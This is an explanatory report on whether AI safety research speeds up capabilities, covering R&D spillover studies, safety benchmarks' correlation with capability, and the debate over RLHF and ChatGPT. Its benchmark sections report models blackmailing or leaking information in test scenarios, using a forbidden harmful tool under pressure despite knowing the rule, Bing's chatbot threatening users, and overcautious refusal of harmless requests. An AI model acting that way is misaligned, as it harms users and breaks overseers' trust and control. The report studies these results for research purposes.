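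The size of the effect also depends on how credit is divided, since most patents draw on several research areas. Azoulay and colleagues found that $10 million of funding was associated with 2.5 more patents citing the funded research when they split the credit for each patent equally among areas, and 18.4 more when they gave every area full credit. Full credit makes sense only if the patent would have been impossible without each area's contribution. Anyone estimating leakage has to make the same choice when a new AI model draws on dozens of papers, a few of them about safety.

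Patents also differ greatly in value, which a simple count doesn't show. Of the 2.7 extra patents, only about 0.08 concerned drugs that had reached late-stage trials or the market. The effects were also slow to appear. Only a fifth of the grants from the early 1980s led within ten years to research that a patent cited. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was heading towards two fifths.

### Energy grants to small firms

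The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms on topics that it announces each year. Some states automatically add their own money when a local firm wins one, to support young firms whatever their technology. As a result, some technologies receive more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used these top-ups as a natural experiment.

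They also used a method that doesn't rely on citations, comparing the wording of the department's announcements with the abstracts of earlier patents in more than 10,000 patent classes. If an announcement used the same words as the patents in a class, they counted money for the announcement's topic as money for that class. They could then check whether classes with a top-up later had more patents, regardless of who filed them.

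For every patent grant recipients produced, other inventors produced three more, 60% of them in the United States. Many of these additional patents were in technologies substantially different from those the grants targeted. Tracking only citations would have missed about half of these spillovers. US policy writers still relied on the three-to-one ratio in 2026, for instance in *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

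The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* contains an earlier version of the analysis, which shows in more detail how far the spillovers reached. It counts only US patents and groups them by how closely their class matched the department's announcement. The table below converts the appendix's costs per patent into patents per $1 million of grants. Each row includes the patents in the row above it.

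| Patents included | By grant recipients | By others in the US | Others' patents per recipient patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Close or medium match | 0.79 | 1.43 | 1.8 |
| Close, medium or loose match | 0.95 | 2.40 | 2.5 |

These spillovers reached well beyond the most similar technologies. Other inventors produced about 0.15 patents per $1 million in the closest classes, about 1.3 in classes of medium similarity and about 1.0 in loosely related ones. Even the recipients did most of their patenting outside the technologies the department had asked for. The figures for close matches are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.70 per $1 million for all US patents in that group, including the recipients'.

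The grants also seem to have discouraged some research. When all three groups of patents were included, each recipient patent was associated with about 2.8 more patents in the same state but outside the recipients' own cities, and 0.8 fewer in other states. The National Academies suggest that competing firms may respond strategically to each other's work. Myers and Lanahan would have overestimated the total effect if they had looked only at the states that won grants.

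Both programmes had broad effects, even though the NIH mainly funds university science and the energy grants go to small companies that hope to sell something. Research on the wider economy also finds large spillovers from public funding. Dyevre (2023) estimated that spillovers from publicly funded research raise firms' productivity two to three times as much as those from private research, with the largest gains for small firms. One possible reason is that public research is closer to basic science. Dyevre (2024), which follows firms and their patents from 1950 to 2020, found that patents from public research were more than twice as likely to rely on scientific publications. Clancy concludes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the unexpected beneficiaries of research often gain more than the intended ones.

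If the same holds in AI, open, basic safety research funded by a philanthropic grant may spread further than safety work a company does for its own product. A funder who wants safety methods to reach every developer would welcome that, but openness also makes leakage into capabilities work more likely.

### Clean and dirty patents

Unlike these two programmes, energy research has a neighbouring technology that funders want to hold back, because climate policy is meant to encourage clean technology at the expense of dirty technology. In *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2013) compared citations to about 1.2 million inventions from 1950 to 2005. Clean inventions, such as solar panels and electric cars, made up 15% of the inventions, and the rest involved fossil fuels.

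Other things being equal, clean inventions received 43% more citations than dirty ones. The gap was 49% in electricity generation and 35% in transport, and it had been growing for fifty years. The gap remained when the economists excluded citations added by examiners and firms' citations to their own patents. Patents that cited clean inventions were also more influential, by a measure the economists adapted from Google's method for ranking web pages.

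Their best explanation is that clean technology is new. Other new fields, including information technology and robotics, also had larger spillovers than the average invention, and most had larger spillovers than clean technology. AI safety is new, but so is most of the capabilities research it competes with. Novelty therefore gives little reason to expect safety research to spill over more than capabilities research does.

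The study's "grey" inventions make a dirty technology less dirty, for example by reducing a petrol engine's fuel use. In this respect they are closer to AI safety research than the clean inventions are, because most safety research tries to make existing kinds of AI safer. Grey inventions had smaller spillovers than clean inventions but larger ones than other dirty inventions. This suggests that research that improves an existing technology can be useful to others even when it isn't radically new.

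The 43% gap covers citations from every technology, so it doesn't measure leakage. All of a clean patent's extra citations might come from other inventors working on clean technology. The closest equivalent of leakage would be the number of useful ideas that inventors working on dirty technology take from clean research.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also point out that the benefit of funding clean research depends on what it displaces. The economy gains from clean technology's larger spillovers if the inventors would otherwise have worked on dirty technology, but it may gain nothing if they would have worked in information technology. Likewise, a safety grant's net leakage depends on whether the people hired with it would otherwise have worked on capabilities.

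### Moving researchers and money

Even if ideas spread easily between fields, researchers and firms may not switch fields easily. In 2016, the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues reported that car companies did more research on clean engines when fuel prices, including tax, were higher. But companies also tended to continue with the kind of research they had done before, whether clean or dirty, so prices had to overcome this tendency to change a company's direction.

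Individual scientists are also expensive to redirect. In 2020, Kyle Myers examined how health scientists responded when the NIH offered money for particular topics, and found that even a small change of topic took a lot of funding. This suggests that a funder who wants experts in other subjects to work on AI safety would have to pay much more than the research itself costs.

More money may also raise pay without producing much more research. Austan Goolsbee argued this in 1998 about US government funding, most of which went on salaries while the number of scientists could grow only slowly. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, raise the same concern about policies that subsidise firms on the assumption that higher demand for inventors will bring in more of them.

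The size of the problem depends on how readily people enter the field. Suppose all research money goes on pay, and the number of researchers grows by η% when pay rises by 1%. A 1% larger budget then buys about η/(1+η)% more researchers, and the rest goes into higher pay. A 10% larger budget buys only about 3% more researchers if η is 0.5, and nearly 7% more if η is 2. Because new people need time to train, η is usually higher over ten years than over one.

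Safety funders spend far less than the largest AI companies, so they probably have little effect on machine-learning engineers' salaries and can hire more engineers by matching market pay. Experienced safety researchers are far scarcer, and if several funders compete for them, much of the money could go to higher pay. Such grants would add little safety research and would also do little to speed up AI capabilities.

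Crowding out can also happen within a single organisation. The energy grants belong to a wider federal programme called Small Business Innovation Research, and Wallsten found that grants from this programme replaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Safety funding could therefore help capabilities even if the safety method itself is of no use in capabilities research. If a company uses a $1 million safety grant to pay for work it would have done anyway, it has $1 million of its own money to spend on something else. If it spends that money on capabilities, the grant has in effect funded capabilities research.

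Other studies have found the opposite effect. According to the National Academies, a 2017 study by Howell compared firms that narrowly won energy grants with firms that narrowly missed them, and estimated that each additional patent cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million. If the grants had only replaced the firms' own spending, there should have been no additional patents. In *From Public Labs to Private Firms*, Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues studied a French programme that gave several billion euros to groups of academic laboratories. The quarter of firms whose work was closest to the funded science increased their own research effort by 20% compared with the quarter furthest from it.

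Defence spending provides another test, since governments set it largely for military reasons. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in defence research budgets to estimate how public research affects private research in wealthy countries. Stivella cites their work, along with research on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, as evidence that large public projects can draw in private innovation.

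These findings don't necessarily conflict. A company can easily use a grant to replace money it would have spent on the same project, whereas universities mostly do research that companies would not have paid for but may later build on. The risk of crowding out is therefore probably highest when a funder supports safety work that a company already has commercial reasons to do.

### What carries over to AI

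The health and energy studies make it hard to believe that safety research benefits only safety. But a benefit outside the target area isn't always the kind of leakage that worries some safety funders. Azoulay and colleagues' data covered 17 NIH institutes. As an illustration, if the 2.2 extra patents for other diseases had been spread evenly over the other 16 institutes, each would have received about 0.14 patents, or 4% of the total. Someone worried about spillovers into one particular disease would then have found very little, even though most of the benefit went to diseases the grant was not for.

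AI safety probably has fewer neighbouring fields, and the closest is capabilities research, which shares many of its methods. Capabilities could therefore receive a larger share of the spillovers from safety research than this 4% suggests. Some spillovers would also go to other uses, such as privacy or medical software, and some safety results are useful only for safety. The share that goes to capabilities can't be estimated from the medical figures.

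Spillovers also depend on the size of the programme. In medicine, 10% more NIH funding for a research area raised the number of related company patents by about 4%. But the NIH paid for 28% of all US medical research in 2008, not far behind the drug companies' 37%. Philanthropic safety funders pay for a much smaller share of AI research, so raising their budgets by 10% should change the total by much less.

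Most of the methods behind these estimates don't work well for AI, because AI researchers patent few of their ideas. Citations between papers are a possible substitute, but a company can use a published safety method in a commercial model without writing a paper about it. Matching texts, as Myers and Lanahan did, can find spillovers that citations miss, but only if the resulting inventions eventually become public. It also requires the two fields to use different words, and papers on safety and capabilities often describe the same models and training methods in the same terms. For the same reason, Jaffe's index would show that a company's safety and capabilities teams are very close, but not whether either had helped the other.

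Secrecy can both hide and reduce leakage. If a company's safety team discovers a better way to train models and tells only its colleagues, the company's capabilities improve and no outsider can measure the effect. But rival companies learn nothing until the method gets out or they find it themselves, whereas a published method is available to everyone at once. Secret safety research may therefore do more to help one developer get ahead, while published research may do more to speed up the whole field.

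Ideas also spread much faster in AI than in medicine. If spillovers took as long as they do in the NIH data, most of those from a grant made today would arrive after 2036, too late to matter much to someone who expects AI to become dangerous within five years. But AI researchers can try a preprint's method within a week of its release, so almost all the gross leakage could fall within those five years. Researchers in a fast-moving field also rediscover ideas quickly, however, which reduces net leakage.

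Switching research topics is probably easier in AI than the evidence from other fields suggests. A cancer biologist who switches to heart disease may need new equipment and years of reading, but an engineer who has been training language models can start testing them for deception with much the same skills. This makes it cheaper to bring people into safety research than Myers's results suggest, but also easier for them to move back to capabilities.

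AI has more results from standardized tests than most fields do. Researchers run the same tests on dozens of models, and many of the results are public. These results can show whether models that score higher on safety also tend to be more capable, though not where an idea came from.

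## How closely do safety scores track general capabilities?

If safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, a higher score is weak evidence that safety research has added anything. Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Safetywashing* (2024), using dozens of models and many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks, each with a scoring rule). About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capabilities closely.

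"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capabilities as progress on safety. A company may do it to look responsible, or a researcher to get a grant, but it can also be unintentional, because people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research.

### Calculating a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns that varies most from model to model. If B is the rescaled table and v holds the weights, then:

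Capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼvⱼ

For the 26 chat models they tested, this single number captured 70.8% of the variation across all twelve benchmarks.

Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, reversing some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant safer. The capabilities correlation is Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is:

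ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models. The table below gives invented scores for five models.

| Model | Reasoning test | Knowledge test | Capabilities score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 45 | −1.70 | 30 | 55 |
| Q | 50 | 40 | −1.43 | 45 | 70 |
| R | 60 | 65 | 0.23 | 40 | 35 |
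| S | 70 | 70 | 0.97 | 60 | 60 |
| T | 80 | 80 | 1.93 | 75 | 50 |

When there are only two capability tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component gives each test a weight of 1/√2. Model P is 1.41 standard deviations below average in reasoning and 0.99 below in knowledge, so its capabilities score is −(1.41 + 0.99)/√2, or −1.70.

The models rank in the same order on the quiz as on the capabilities score, except that Q and R swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −30%.

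Ranks leave out the size of the differences between scores. If T had scored 61 on the quiz instead of 75, the correlation would still be 90%. So Ren and colleagues also looked at how steeply each safety score rose with capabilities.

Their benchmark for a high correlation was the 81.5% correlation between maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two US college admission tests. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to tell apart from another capability test. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

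### What the 2024 study found

The table shows some of the results for chat models. These models are now old, so the figures describe how the benchmarks behaved in 2024.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
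| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

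The list of safety benchmarks includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't fully check.

More capable models were better at recognising moral norms but did not behave better. They were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The same was true among base models, which have had only the first, broad stage of training. The models' scores on the MACHIAVELLI benchmark differed little, so that result is less worrying than it looks.

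Results on robustness benchmarks varied widely with the kind of attack. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and other changes to ordinary language questions, had a capabilities correlation of 65.5%. The correlation for the original questions was 61.7%, so the changes did little to make AdvGLUE measure something different. Three sets of jailbreaks had correlations between −28.4% and −42.8%. With 26 unrelated models and no real correlation, the figure would fall between about −39% and 39% in 95% of cases. The jailbreak results are therefore better evidence that capability didn't help than that it did harm.

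Image models showed a similar split. Scores for recognising difficult natural photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, but scores for resisting tiny, calculated changes to an image had a −41.8% correlation with it.

The strong negative figure for weapons knowledge is unsurprising, because models that know more biology also know more dangerous biology. WMDP tests for that dangerous knowledge, and correct answers count against the model. Still, capability growth made models less safe by default on this measure. Ren and colleagues conclude that more capable AI isn't automatically safer overall, even though many safety scores improve.

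Calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) shows how much the choice of metric can matter. For this test they compared scores with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, instead of with the capabilities score. Calibration correlated with accuracy at 20.1% when they measured it by root-mean-square calibration error, but at 95.5% when they used the Brier score, another common metric. The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

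(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This version of the Brier score is for a model that is equally confident in every answer, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The less calibrated model gets the better score because it is more accurate.

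The Brier score works better for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy then stays about the same. But Ren and colleagues doubt that people will follow such rules about how to use a benchmark once it is popular. One version of the bias benchmark BBQ includes the answer in the text, and BBQ's creators present it only as a comparison for the version that tests for bias. Google DeepMind and other developers have still reported it as a safety result, although its capabilities correlation was 76.8%.

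A high correlation can help in deciding what to work on. If a safety property improves as models grow, researchers may do more good by studying problems that growth won't solve. This argument only works if the benchmark measures the property people care about. Models that know more facts do better on TruthfulQA, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether they would lie when lying helped them reach a goal.

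### Newer models and different tests

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) repeated this kind of comparison for benchmarks that test models as agents, which act through software tools. It measured capability by MMLU and GPQA. It also put the models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information.

Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −44%. The correlation shrank to −16% when the researchers added 19 models, including Grok-4.3, and was 7% among the added models alone. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance rose from 8% with 21 models to 34% with 41.

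These shifts might mean that capability and safety have started to improve together, but the data are too uncertain to tell. The 95% interval for the change in the blackmail and leaking result runs from −25 to +78 percentage points, and the interval for the jailbreak result also includes zero.

Results from small groups of models are especially unreliable. Wang and colleagues at first found that, among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew groups of seven at random from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

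The results also depend on whose models are in the sample. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was 59% among eight OpenAI models and −90% among five Qwen models, though groups this small prove little individually. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3. Something other than general knowledge must explain most of that gap, and how the developers trained their models is an obvious candidate.

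In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, testing 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models. Among the remaining 48, they checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked models in a similar order.

Scores on capability benchmarks mostly correlated with one another, but scores on safety benchmarks often didn't. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capabilities was negative, meaning more capable models tended to do worse. The unsafe-behaviour result fits the 2024 results, since that group includes WMDP and a sycophancy test. The main patterns held for models released both before and after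 October 2024.

Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ was again more closely related to reasoning than to bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

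Some of these patterns come from the tests' format. Two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or written answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format had about twice as strong an effect as testing the same concept. Most of the capability benchmarks in the 2024 study were multiple choice, as were TruthfulQA and GPQA, but the jailbreak tests used written answers. Format may therefore have widened the gap between the jailbreak tests and the other two, but it can't fully explain it, because MT-Bench uses written answers and still had a correlation of 78.7%.

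Desai and colleagues also found that models that refused harmful requests more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A developer could raise a model's refusal score just by making it more cautious, which would make it less useful and no more capable.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how 12 models behaved when following the rules got in the way of finishing a task. Each model had a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one, and was told that either would complete the task. The safe tool always returned an error, and up to 12 messages put the model under growing pressure to finish. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it.

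When asked, the models said in over 99% of cases that the forbidden tool was not allowed. As with ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, knowing the rules was different from following them. The correlation between general capability and safety under pressure was only about 10%, but with 12 models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −50% to 64%. (This study used an ordinary correlation of scores instead of ranks.)

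Sehwag and colleagues measured capability using LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. The 2024 study classified the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark. Likewise, GPQA was a safety benchmark in 2024 but made up half of the capability measure in the 2026 audit. A test's score is poor evidence of differential progress if researchers can't agree on whether the test measures safety or capability.

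The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more optimistic about the trend. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, for example by following their developers' written rules more closely. But he thinks alignment is improving too slowly given the rising stakes, and that dishonesty and vulnerability to attacks remain unsolved. He presents these as his intuitions, and the graphs contain no data.

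A safety score can rise while expected harm grows. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 2% of tasks and its successor in 1%. If people trust the successor with tasks where a mistake does four times as much harm, the expected harm per task doubles.

### Why a correlation doesn't measure leakage

A high capabilities correlation suggests that developers can raise a safety score by building a stronger model, but it doesn't show that safety research makes models stronger. For example, a method that taught a model to avoid the misconceptions in TruthfulQA might leave its maths and coding abilities unchanged.

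Even the first conclusion needs some care, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on base models, which haven't had that training. The correlations were somewhat lower but still high, at 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

A safety score can track capabilities across ordinary models even if a particular safety method adds little to capabilities, as the anomaly-detection example shows. One method that Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted raised both accuracy and detection, but the resulting model was no better at detection than other models with the same accuracy. It was also possible, however, to improve detection without changing accuracy much.

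Safety research can also advance capabilities when its benchmark has a low capabilities correlation. For example, a team studying jailbreaks might find a cheaper way to produce training data. If developers use it to improve their models' coding, the research has contributed to capabilities, even though jailbreak resistance itself has a low capabilities correlation. The correlation describes scores on a benchmark across a group of models. It doesn't measure how much a research method advances capabilities, which depends on the method and how people use it.

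A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good, either, since scoring models by coin toss would also give a correlation close to zero. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues audited, asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Models' accuracy on the safe records had a correlation of only 16% with MMLU, but a model could get a perfect score on this measure by calling every record safe. On the benchmark's official measure, a model that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

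Safety benchmarks that correlate highly with capabilities could still cause leakage indirectly, by changing what safety researchers work on. If the easiest way to raise a popular safety score is to make the model more capable, researchers have a reason to do that. Ren and colleagues believe this has already happened in scalable oversight, where they see many methods as repackaged attempts to improve maths and question answering. Their correlations make this plausible, but we can't tell from them how much those methods added to capabilities, or whether AI companies would have found the methods anyway.

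They recommend reporting how closely scores on each new safety benchmark correlate with general capabilities, and funders could require this too. That would help expose exaggerated claims of safety progress, but a funder worried that safety research will speed up capabilities would need to test the safety methods directly.

### How to measure leakage directly

A controlled experiment with many copies of the same model could provide the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for. Researchers would train one group with the safety method, train a second for just as long on ordinary data, and leave a third unchanged. They would then test all the copies for safety and on a wide range of ordinary tasks.

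Suppose the untouched copies average 58 on the ordinary tasks, the copies with ordinary training 61, and the copies with safety training 62. Extra training of any kind accounts for three of the four points the safety-trained copies gained, so the leakage is one point. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on models of several sizes, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

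This would probably underestimate leakage, since the safety researchers weren't trying to improve capabilities. A second experiment could give teams of engineers equal budgets to build the most capable model they can, and allow only a randomly chosen half of the teams to use the method. The difference in capabilities between the two groups' models would show how much the method helps someone who is trying to improve capabilities.

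Net leakage is harder to measure because it depends on how soon others would have found the method. Researchers could share an unpublished method with a random half of a group of willing developers, then measure how far the other half falls behind and how quickly it catches up. But there are few frontier developers, and they might refuse to take part or hear about the method from one another. For methods that are already public, researchers could check whether other developers were working on the same idea before publication, which would be easier but provide weaker evidence.

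## Did alignment training speed up AI capabilities?

Nobody ran controlled experiments like these when the main alignment methods were new, so the evidence on whether those methods sped up capabilities is mostly historical. RLHF is the most disputed case. Researchers worried about AI risk did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. RLHF clearly made language models more useful. Estimates of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result range from a few days to a few months, largely because people disagree about what would have happened without it.

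### How preference training works

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question, it may answer or add more similar questions. RLHF makes it more likely to do what the person wanted. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists three components of RLHF: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

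OpenAI used all three to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Next, the model wrote four to nine answers to each of many prompts, and contractors ranked them. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. It predicts the chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B as:

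1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a contractor chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is, on average:

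r − β × ln(π/π₀)

Here π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this step, and β sets how strongly changes are penalised. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model that changes too much can produce answers that score well but people would dislike.

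### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used preference learning to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A simple simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

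Christiano was interested in the harder problem of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. He found that most machine-learning researchers thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be worth considering, so he set out to show it was practical. An early attempt with language models in 2017 wasn't promising, but a team led by Geoffrey Irving completed a later attempt in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and some of its members began applying the results to OpenAI's products.

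This led to InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The last stage of training took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

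*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short post from around that time, recommended the work even to people interested purely in capabilities, because it achieved "equal performance" with about a hundredth of the parameters. That overstates the result. People preferred the small model's answers on the kinds of prompts OpenAI's customers sent, but the small model still knew much less. RLHF on its own lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard reading and translation tests, and OpenAI mixed pretraining text back in to limit the damage. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a set of academic and professional exams in 2023, and its average score on the multiple-choice questions was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

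RLHF therefore seems to have contributed to AI progress mainly by making products more useful, and much less by making models more capable. Christiano made a similar point in an early 2023 defence of his work. The defence rests on four premises: RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, others would have developed it anyway, safety researchers are too few to speed up the field much, and later alignment methods needed RLHF.

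### Did RLHF matter commercially?

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes Christiano as writing that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers could fix many of the obvious problems with simpler tricks.

InstructGPT's results partly support him. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, but only 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to follow. By the reward formula, those rates correspond to gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9 points, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap. But imitation did not always do nearly as well. In 2020, Christiano's team found that people preferred its model's summaries to those of much larger models trained only by imitation.

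Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had just shown how much RLHF mattered. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

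The last claim is too strong. OpenAI had improved the underlying model considerably since GPT-3, and ChatGPT was free and easy to use. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive recalls that the model had been available to developers for about ten months before ChatGPT came out. If so, much of people's excitement came from the chat window. Christiano also pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second used reinforcement learning, and the comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference between them.

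However, that comparison leaves out part of RLHF's contribution. OpenAI trained the older model, text-davinci-002, to imitate model answers that human reviewers had rated highly. If "RLHF" covers all training on human ratings, the older model had already benefited from it.

Habryka found more support in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF could determine whether a product was viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF. The case is weak evidence on RLHF, but it shows why average quality can be a poor guide to commercial value. Two models may answer ordinary questions equally well but respond very differently to users who try to provoke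 them, and those responses matter a lot for a company's reputation.

The argument over the $10 billion was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, including spending inside Google and Microsoft. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5% on that basis. He estimated that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly into building AGI and he gave some weight to the possibility of a much worse race between companies.

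Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would be a speed-up of at least four to eight weeks. By the earlier break-even calculation, assuming steady progress, an eight-week speed-up is worth accepting if RLHF advanced safety by more than eight weeks' worth of research. All these figures are guesses, but they differ much less than the tone of the debate suggests.

OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT also matters, because a company can use RLHF without starting a race. Christiano noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant and used it for research without attracting attention. He wanted critics to object to companies stirring up excitement to gain an advantage, rather than to the safety research.

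### Would others have developed it?

Christiano thought RLHF was bound to happen once it became commercially important. OpenAI already had a strong reinforcement-learning team under John Schulman, who he thought would have developed RLHF or something just as good. Habryka disagreed, pointing out that no capabilities lab except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI, had set up its own RLHF system in the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

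DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. One of its senior authors, Irving, had led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language models. Sparrow therefore shows how researchers take methods with them when they change labs, and is little evidence of whether someone else would have found this method independently.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued more generally that good ideas can go unused for years. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Laboratories then began training models to reason this way.

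Altman's ten months may support Conjecture less than they seem to, because OpenAI's own restrictions may have been part of why the market was slow. Altman says OpenAI kept encouraging developers to build a chat product and nobody quite did. But commenters on the transcript of his interview pointed out that OpenAI had banned most interesting chatbots for a long time. It also didn't let outsiders fine-tune the newer model.

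Conjecture also argued that small early gains have large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential for a while. An early gain does raise capabilities by a growing amount, but the time it saves stays the same. If capabilities double every year, a method that raises them by 5% brings every later level forward by about 26 days, whether somebody discovers it in 2017 or 2022. In either case, the net gain ends once others would have found the method.

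An early discovery has a lasting effect if it also makes the field grow faster, for example by attracting investors. Suppose a method gives the field a six-month lead, and progress is 10% faster during those six months. Every later milestone then arrives about 18 days sooner, even after everybody has the method. This is the most plausible way RLHF could have had a lasting effect, and it depends on how much of the investment boom ChatGPT caused.

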